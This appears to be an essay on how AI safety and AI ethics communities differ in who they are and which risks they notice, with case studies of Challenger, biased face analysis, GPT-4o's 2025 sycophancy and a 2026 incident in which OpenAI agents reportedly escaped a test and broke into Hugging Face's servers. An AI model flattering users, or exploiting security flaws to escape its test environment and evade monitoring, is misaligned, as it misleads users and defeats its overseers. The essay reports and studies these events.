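Acuna and Liang used software to guess authors' gender and race from their names, so those percentages are approximate. They were surprised that AI ethics authors were more often white than computer science authors. One likely reason is that China accounted for 19% of authorships at the computer science conferences but only eight authorships in total at the ethics ones. About 3% of authors were Black at both sets of conferences.

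A survey of people connected with FAccT found similar training, though only 60 of the 918 people invited replied. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) report that 75% had expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some people counted in both. Two-thirds of those who gave their politics were liberal, and none were conservative or libertarian. About 42% said they belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group.

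Newer studies cover narrower groups. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) grouped language technology researchers by the keywords attached to them. Women made up 40% of researchers working on bias and 34% of those working on ethics, compared with 20% in sentiment analysis (classifying the feelings expressed in a text). On average, 87% of researchers in fairness-related areas worked in Europe or North America, compared with 73% in other areas. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined 692 publications on AI bias and found that the United States led in every area. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found that only about 5% of contributions in earlier years came from the Global South, although the share rose markedly in 2023.

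AI ethics could therefore have gaps of its own. According to *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), 84% of the FAccT papers it analysed from 2018 to 2022 drew their human participants exclusively from Western countries, and 63% exclusively from the United States. Researchers who study overlooked groups may still know little about, for example, how a lending app treats borrowers in Nairobi.

A few people who notice a problem and publish on it can redirect a field while barely changing its demographic averages. Tafesse, in *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, studied three AI ethics conferences and reports that scholars of colour have set much of the field's research agenda, though they remain underrepresented among participants.

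### How ideas spread in AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how its ideas spread through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work.

Suppose a classmate of Karin's joins a student group that discusses the future of AI. On a forum the group recommends, he reads that advanced AI might escape human control. A career adviser tells him that few people work on the problem, and he becomes convinced that it is urgent after reading forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. He then enters a competition for ideas about controlling AI, judged by people whose papers he has read. He has the same degree as Karin but has learned to look for different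 failures. This is also socialisation, though most of it happened outside his courses and before he had an employer.

Donations helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects through a foundation linked to his exchange, FTX, which soon went bankrupt. Transformer reports that another funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticisms of the field a little more credible.

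Those criticisms are mostly about insularity. AI safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and funders, and many publish on their own forum, LessWrong, before or instead of submitting to a journal. This lets them react to a new model within days, but language researchers outside the community complain that newcomers "rediscover" existing methods. Transformer also describes a paper that warns of groupthink in research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper suggests that researchers who already fear such behaviour may be too quick to see it in ambiguous results. If so, the community could raise false alarms as well as overlook risks.

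Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in the same depth, so their work can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Describing how an idea spreads also doesn't establish why people accept it. Karin's classmate might have changed his mind because his friends had, or because the argument was good.

### Where AI safety draws its boundary

Whether a risk counts as an AI safety problem depends partly on how people define the field. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three definitions:

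- **The Safety Conception:** a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems.
- **The Catastrophic Conception:** the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
- **The Engineering Conception:** the field is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

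An interview study of people wrongly flagged by a benefits office's fraud detector falls under the Safety Conception but not the Catastrophic Conception. A philosophical argument that a capable AI would seek power falls under both, but not under the Engineering Conception, because it doesn't use engineering methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but often speak and act as if one of the narrower definitions were true, which makes bias, misinformation and privacy seem marginal. They argue for the Safety Conception because it explains what otherwise unrelated projects in the field have in common and encourages people to judge work by how much harm it could prevent. They also point out that a field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments consult.

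Researchers may miss a risk because they think it belongs to another field, which has little to do with their gender or degree. For example, a student who learns that bias is outside AI safety may stop reading about it. Widening the definition of AI safety to include bias might not change what the student reads, because a researcher can agree that bias is a safety problem and still leave it to someone else.

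Company policies reflect a similar division. Silva and Oduro (2026) note in *Whose Safety?* that leading developers' safety frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most don't include racial discrimination among the harms that trigger extra safeguards, although Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks cover discrimination. A developer may know that its model treats some groups worse and still have no rule that requires anyone to act.

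### How far apart the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide using co-authorship. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by whether they used terms typical of safety, ethics or both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. This is a strong preference, since random pairing would have kept only about half within one community, based on the other figures they report.

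The divide looks less sharp in Roytburg and Miller's other results. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. Their percentages are consistent only if they left these mixed authors out or assigned them to one side, so the 83.1% figure provides little information about half of the people in the study.

Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between the communities depends on a few well-connected authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from co-authorship patterns across the whole field. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% after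 shuffling.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning that the papers didn't discuss the other field's positions in any depth. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. The researchers' own scores initially agreed only moderately with the model's, and they changed some of theirs after reading its reasons. The exact split among the rarer kinds of engagement is therefore uncertain, but disengagement is so common that a few doubtful cases wouldn't change the overall result.

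A paper on fair lending has little reason to discuss rogue AI agents, so leaving them out doesn't necessarily show ignorance of the risk. Such omissions are more worrying when both fields study the same problem, such as why a model produces a particular answer. Ethics researchers often ask whether a rejected applicant can understand and challenge a decision, while safety researchers ask what is happening inside the model and whether they can control it. A method from one field might reveal faults that matter to the other. But none of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found bringing the fields together dealt with resistance to deliberate attacks, while a fifth of the papers that didn't engage with the other field did.

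### The argument from social position

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, offered a more critical explanation for the divide in 2024. They argued that much of AI safety descends from overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). In Silva and Oduro's summary of the argument, these movements inherited ideas about intelligence and human worth from early eugenics, and their members imagine either a technological paradise or extinction, which makes harms to only part of humanity seem minor by comparison.

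In an argument that resembles standpoint theory, Silva and Oduro also connect what the field calls a catastrophe to who its members are. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he stood for all of humanity, so the field reserves the word "catastrophe" for harms that could reach him. It classes discrimination against Black people as bias, even when the effects are devastating.

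They tested the argument on the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to sort them by topic. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Harm to people or social groups came up in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Their definitions partly guaranteed this result, because they classed papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a problem of advanced AI. Another of their measures doesn't depend on this classification. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the 254 had found that filters for toxic language, themselves a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English. The abstracts don't show whether the people who designed such filters knew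 of this problem or had thought to check for it.

Public statements by prominent safety advocates suggest that they are aware of harms such as discrimination and surveillance but consider them less serious than human extinction or replacement by machines. When Rolling Stone asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about risks that Gebru had written about, he said that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, replied that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct.

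Defenders of AI safety can reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. People may warn of a risk mainly because it threatens them, and the risk can still be real. But their position could also explain why they overlook risks that mainly affect others. The reply therefore defends AI safety's warnings better than it answers the charge that the field neglects other risks.

The fear of losing control of machines is also older than the movements Gebru and Torres describe. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a coming "dominance of the machine". This weakens the claim that effective altruism or longtermism produced the fear, but it does little to weaken the broader claim about social position, since Wiener was a professor at an elite university.

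Since the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss uncontrolled AI systems as the fantasy of a privileged group. The break-ins don't show that AI will cause human extinction, or that the AI safety field was right to pay so little attention to race.

Most of the growth in AI safety research has come from researchers outside the original community. In one tally of safety papers, five of the nine from 2019 were linked to organisations or funders that specialise in AI safety, compared with only 150 of the 954 from 2026. The newcomers' backgrounds may not be very different, though. Among effective altruists, at least, the share of men has hardly changed since 2018.

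The share of safety papers mentioning harm to people was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025, while the number of papers grew more than thirtyfold. If the original members' social position explained the field's priorities, the arrival of many outsiders might have changed them. Newcomers may take on the field's existing questions, whatever their own backgrounds. The share may also have stayed low because Silva and Oduro's sorting rule would class many papers about social harm as ethics, no matter who wrote them.

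### Whether AI ethics discounted growing capabilities

Critics of AI ethics say, in turn, that its researchers were so used to exposing exaggerated claims about AI that they were slow to see it becoming powerful. They often cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described language models as systems that string words together without reference to meaning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 paper arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

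That was often a fair description of the AI systems then in use. A fraud detector that confuses two people with similar names is dangerous because it works badly. But it was a much less useful guide to later systems, and the agents that broke into computers in 2026 plainly had abilities that earlier ones lacked. *Stochastic Parrots*, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", is a less clear example. It treated the growth of language models as a source of harm, though not mainly because they might become too capable.

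An argument from social position would apply as well to AI ethics researchers as to AI safety researchers. Researchers who work with people harmed by faulty software see AI at its worst, while safety researchers who test the newest models see it at its most capable. Each group could draw a reasonable conclusion from an unrepresentative set of systems. Critics could also say that left-wing scholars have a motive to treat talk of powerful AI as corporate advertising, but that motive wouldn't show that the scholars were wrong, just as Sam Bankman-Fried's funding of AI safety doesn't show that its concerns are wrong.

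There is little evidence that AI ethics as a whole denied AI's capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the label "AI capability deniers" an oversimplification. They found that ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's outlook outright, but only 1.48% of ethics papers, or about 26, did so. The rest may have accepted that AI was becoming more capable, doubted it or not addressed it. Ethics researchers have also begun to study the behaviour of AI agents and deliberate attacks on language models, which used to be mainly safety topics.

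Most published AI safety research is ordinary technical work on current models. In Silva and Oduro's data, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or controlling AI systems that might resist. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpreting models, provoking failures or training models to behave as intended. Many of the researchers behind that work presumably had catastrophic risks in mind, and much of the work on such risks never appears at conferences.

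### What could explain the difference

Occupation alone can't explain why the two communities stress different risks. Acuna and Liang found that 70% of AI ethics authors in 2018–2020 worked mainly in computer science or AI. In Silva and Oduro's newer data, 66% of ethics papers appeared at the same machine-learning and language conferences that publish nearly all the safety papers. Those roughly 2,780 ethics papers outnumber all the safety papers. Many people with much the same technical training therefore chose to study unfairness. Additional training in law or sociology may have influenced some of them, but most of the authors Acuna and Liang counted did not come from such fields.

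On these figures, gender is also a weak explanation, because men made up nearly the same share of AI ethics authors as of effective altruists. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that demographics played a limited role in how effective altruists ranked causes in 2024. An earlier wave, described in *EA Survey*, found that men, white people and younger people were more likely to favour longtermist causes over nearer ones, even after controlling for other factors. So gender and race may have some influence, but less than critics of AI safety tend to suggest.

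Broad political labels don't separate the communities either, since about two-thirds of the FAccT respondents were liberal and 70% of effective altruists leaned left. Jakesch and colleagues found a link between liberal politics and concern for fairness, so we might expect both communities to care about fairness. Finer political distinctions might matter more. Some FAccT respondents wrote in "socialist", and the survey of effective altruists included a small group of libertarians, but neither sample is good enough to test this.

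Moral outlook is a better predictor of which risks people prioritize. In the 2024 survey, effective altruists who thought the far future mattered most, or who were comfortable pursuing a small chance of an enormous benefit, tended to prioritize AI risks more, and global poverty and climate change less. The associations were only moderate, and someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years can worry about it without holding any particular view about future generations. Nobody seems to have asked AI ethics researchers the same moral questions, so the survey can't show whether moral outlook explains the gap between the communities.

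Effective altruists also disagree about their movement's shift towards longtermist causes. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 30% of roughly 250 active members approved of the shift and about 35% did not. Researchers from Rethink Priorities disputed the impression this gave, because in their own data AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest among the several hundred people who worked for the movement's organisations or directly on its causes.

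Rethink Priorities found that engagement, meaning how involved people said they were in effective altruism, predicted their priorities in these surveys far better than anything else it examined. Highly engaged people gave AI risks a higher priority, while less engaged people put more weight on climate change and global poverty. We would expect this pattern if networks spread concern about AI, as Ahmed and colleagues describe, if people who already fear AI get more involved because the movement offers them jobs, or if people who disagree drift away, as in Schneider's model. Following new members for several years could separate these explanations.

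Funding probably reinforces the effects of these networks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers in the tally, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. A graduate student who worries equally about biased hiring software and runaway agents may choose the topic that comes with a salary. But most safety papers from 2026 had no link to a specialist organisation or funder, so this money can't account for all of the field's growth. AI ethics also has wealthy backers, and Google supplied more authors to AI ethics conferences between 2018 and 2020 than any other institution.

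## Cases: who noticed first and what was done

Case histories can sometimes trace a risk from when someone notices it to the decision about what to do, which surveys and experiments seldom do. This is possible only if an investigator or a company publishes what people knew and when. The best documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which did not involve AI.

### Challenger

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed in cold weather, and Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

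Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had seen the danger a year earlier, when he inspected the hardware from the coldest launch to date and found that a lot of hot gas had blown past the seals. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly describes how he and his colleagues spent the day before the launch trying to persuade their managers not to fly below 53°F (12°C).

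Thiokol first advised NASA to delay the Challenger launch. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts how NASA challenged the data, Thiokol's team asked for a private discussion, and senior managers reversed the advice without seeking their engineers' agreement. One of the managers was told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. According to the Online Ethics Center, the engineers had already convinced Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, but he changed his vote under pressure from NASA and his own company. His background can't explain the change, since it was the same before and after the discussion.

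Several people at NASA also knew about the seals. Since 1982 the agency had listed the O-rings among the parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how NASA imposed a launch restriction in 1985 because of the damage, and how the booster project manager then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials who gave final approval didn't know about the waivers or the engineers' objections. They lacked information that others had, which is different from having a blind spot. The managers below them had the information but apparently didn't think the erosion was critical.

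In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the launch a mistake rather than misconduct, rejecting the popular view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She traced the mistake to what she named the normalisation of deviance. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged seals, engineers made a repair and the next flight also returned safely. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. The engineers partly shared this view. Boisjoly told the commission that some of his test results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

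The engineers' case that night was also weaker than it could have been, because they compared only the damaged flights with one another. One of the flights with gas leaks had launched at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. The commission later compared all the flights and found damage on all four of the coldest launches but on only three of the other 20. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest.

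Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Two losses are too few for a precise rate, but they are consistent with the engineers' estimate and not with the managers'.

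Engineers' views also differed depending on where they worked. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail on a flight.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

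The manufacturer's engineers were over 30 times as optimistic as NASA's, which fits Sjöberg's Promoters better than MacKenzie's doubtful makers. Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government that funded them, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

### Face analysis

Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist at MIT, found that the face-detection software she was using for a project didn't register her face until she put on a white mask. For *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru, who is also Black, tested three companies' programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

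Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the first study hadn't named.

| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | | | 31.4% |
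| Kairos | | | 22.5% |

Buolamwini and Gebru had much the same technical training as the people who built these programs, which counts against trained incapacity as an explanation. Standpoint theory fits better, since Buolamwini found the fault by using such software herself.

But they weren't the first to report that such systems work better on some groups than others. In 2011, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that face-recognition programs from East Asia did relatively better on East Asian faces, and Western programs on white faces. A year later, Brendan Klare and colleagues found that several programs were less accurate on women, Black people and young adults. Both studies tested programs that match faces to identities, not ones that guess gender, but an engineer who had read them would have had good reason to check gender programs for similar gaps.

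The fault was also easy to miss because programs were usually judged by their overall error rate. Buolamwini and Gebru found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one standard collection of test photographs. If a program got 34.7% of them wrong, those errors would add only about 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate on that collection (0.347 × 0.044). An engineer who saw only the overall figure could miss the problem whatever her own skin colour, though she might be more likely to ask for separate figures for each group if software had failed on her.

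The three companies in the first study released new versions within seven months of it, and all three made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. That speed suggests that cost wasn't the main obstacle. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same study, which newspapers covered widely, yet they still had high error rates in the second test. Publicity about a company's own product may therefore do more to prompt repairs than general knowledge of a problem. But the first study hadn't tested Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved from something worse. Amazon also disputed the second test.

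Some of the companies later withdrew products or features. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its feature that guesses gender from faces.

This case is the most likely of the four to have been a blind spot. However, the companies have never published records showing whether their engineers knew about the gap before the first study, so they may have known about it and rated it as minor.

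### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the fault got through the company's checks.

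OpenAI had changed several parts of the model's training at once. One change rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. The company thinks each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

Before the update's release, automated tests mostly gave good results, and a small group of users who received it early seemed to like it. Among OpenAI's expert testers, whom it describes as experienced model designers, some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but none named flattery as the problem. No test measured flattery, although the company's written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Other staff were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work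 wasn't yet part of the release process.

OpenAI trusted favourable numbers over a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had half-noticed the fault, but the company gave their doubts too little weight. OpenAI uses the phrase "blind spot" to describe its tests and metrics, not its staff. It also admits that it hadn't fully recognised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which is closer to a failure to notice. Weidinger and colleagues' comparison with users' complaints suggests that a red team looking for abuse could easily miss this kind of use too.

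Overruling the testers may not have looked reckless at the time. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI models, points out that odd models are common during development and that it can be hard to say what is wrong with them. Suppose five of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about four of those and 16 of the 95 sound ones. A manager who overruled every warning would be right 16 times out of 20 but would release all five faulty updates. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers' unease was justified, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it deserved.

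This is OpenAI's own account, and an honest mistake about metrics is less embarrassing than a decision to put popularity first. Still, the company's proposed remedies mostly concern who has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI promised to treat flattery and similar behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment.

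### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report based on internal messages. According to the report, two employees had already told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said that no further protections followed.

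If that report is right, OpenAI's executives knew about the weakness and didn't act. Later warnings came from the models' behaviour. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. OpenAI has since said that new monitoring software, run on the records of the breach, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The evidence existed, but the company had no system to pick it out in time.

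OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, and the dismissals became a dispute over how freely people who notice risks can talk about them. Tomek Korbak had a doctorate in training language models to behave as intended. Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was its technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator.

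In its first public explanation for dismissing three safety researchers, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed breaches of its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

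Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had stayed within their roles and followed the company's norms at the time.

- Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Wang said the reason given was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.
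- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. He said that senior people supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

They also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

Other details emerged later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with a researcher at an outside safety group. This finding is consistent with either account, because people use disappearing messages both to hide leaks and to protect confidential conversations. Twenty members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and the answer would do more to settle the dispute than anything either side has published.

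The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who doesn't know which act got a colleague fired may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak and colleagues fear this is already happening, but they had left the company by then and had their own dismissals to contest. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence, as would a count of the safety concerns employees raised in the months before and after the dismissals.

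### Incentives and authority as a rival explanation

These cases suggest several ways that people who see a risk could still say nothing about it, or speak up without effect.

Deadlines leave less time to look for problems and make whoever raises one responsible for a delay. Metrics affect which observations count. A tester who feels that a model is slightly off has no number to set against a favourable score, and a single error rate for all faces gives no one a reason to ask about darker-skinned women. Those with authority decide who must prove what. The night before Challenger's launch, the engineers lacked the data to convince managers that flying was unsafe. The managers could instead have been asked to show that it was safe. OpenAI's testers faced a similar burden of proof.

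Feynman found that NASA's standards had gradually slipped for the shuttle's boosters and engines, but not for its flight software. The group that wrote the software worked alongside an independent team whose job was to find its errors, and everyone treated an error found in testing as serious. All three groups worked on the same vehicle, so the difference probably owed more to how NASA organised the work than to the kind of people it hired, though programmers and rocket engineers differ in training.

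Incentives explain the face-analysis case less well. The fault was quick to reduce, and a company gets no obvious benefit from selling a product that fails on many customers. But a company may also have no reason to look for a fault until someone publishes it. Weak incentives and a failure to notice could therefore both have played a part, just as the differences in toxicologists' views by employer could have more than one cause.

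Some kinds of evidence would help to tell them apart.

| Evidence | Suggests a blind spot | Suggests incentives or authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of risks from the same staff, some anonymous and some signed | The risk is missing from both | The risk appears mainly in the anonymous lists |
| Test logs and private messages from before release | Nobody mentions the risk | Somebody raises it and others overrule them |
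| Faults that are cheap to fix | Staff miss them as often as costly ones | Staff fix most of them before release |
| Staff who leave for a neutral employer | They still don't name the risk | They soon begin to name it |
| New managers with different targets, same engineers | The engineers miss the same risks | The engineers report risks they had kept quiet about |

The last two comparisons need care because people can learn about a risk in a new job, and a new manager may give them more time to look. One explanation can also lead to the other over the years. An engineer who hears twice that the release date won't move may stop looking for reasons to move it. By the fifth release, she may really fail to notice a fault, and an investigator who examined only that release would find no sign that she used to be good at spotting them.

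### Cases become famous because something went wrong

Investigators examined Challenger's seals because the shuttle was lost. If it had returned safely, few people would have heard of Boisjoly's warning, and some of his colleagues might have remembered it as a false alarm. Like incident databases, famous cases leave out the risks engineers quietly fixed. They also leave out the warnings managers wrongly accepted and the gambles that succeeded. The engineers made a similar mistake when they compared only flights with damaged seals.

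Warnings are easy to find in hindsight. Suppose 200 people work on a product, and each has an independent 2% chance of having voiced a worry about any particular fault, real or imagined. The chance that at least one of them voiced it is 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). After almost any accident, an investigator could then find someone who had predicted it, even if nobody in the company was good at predicting accidents. Boisjoly's warning was much better than a chance guess, since he had inspected the damage and named a temperature, but a vague remark from a tester may not be.

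The selection of cases also favours the rival explanation. An overruled warning leaves journalists with messages, witnesses and often an angry engineer to draw on. When nobody inside noticed the danger, there may be little to report beyond the harm. Blind spots could therefore be common but appear in few well-known cases.

Feynman partly avoided the problem of studying only what failed by also examining the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. He found that NASA had loosened its safety rules there too. For example, it set the time limit for some turbine blades at the point where inspectors had already found a crack, without the usual safety margin. The engine findings are better evidence of a general weakness than the booster failure alone.

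The same could be done with AI by comparing testers' notes from before each release with the faults that users later found, for every model a laboratory released over a couple of years, including those that caused no trouble. OpenAI's promise to let testers' judgment block a release should produce some of those notes. To judge the testers fairly, the company would also have to record which releases they delayed and what it found when it checked those models again.
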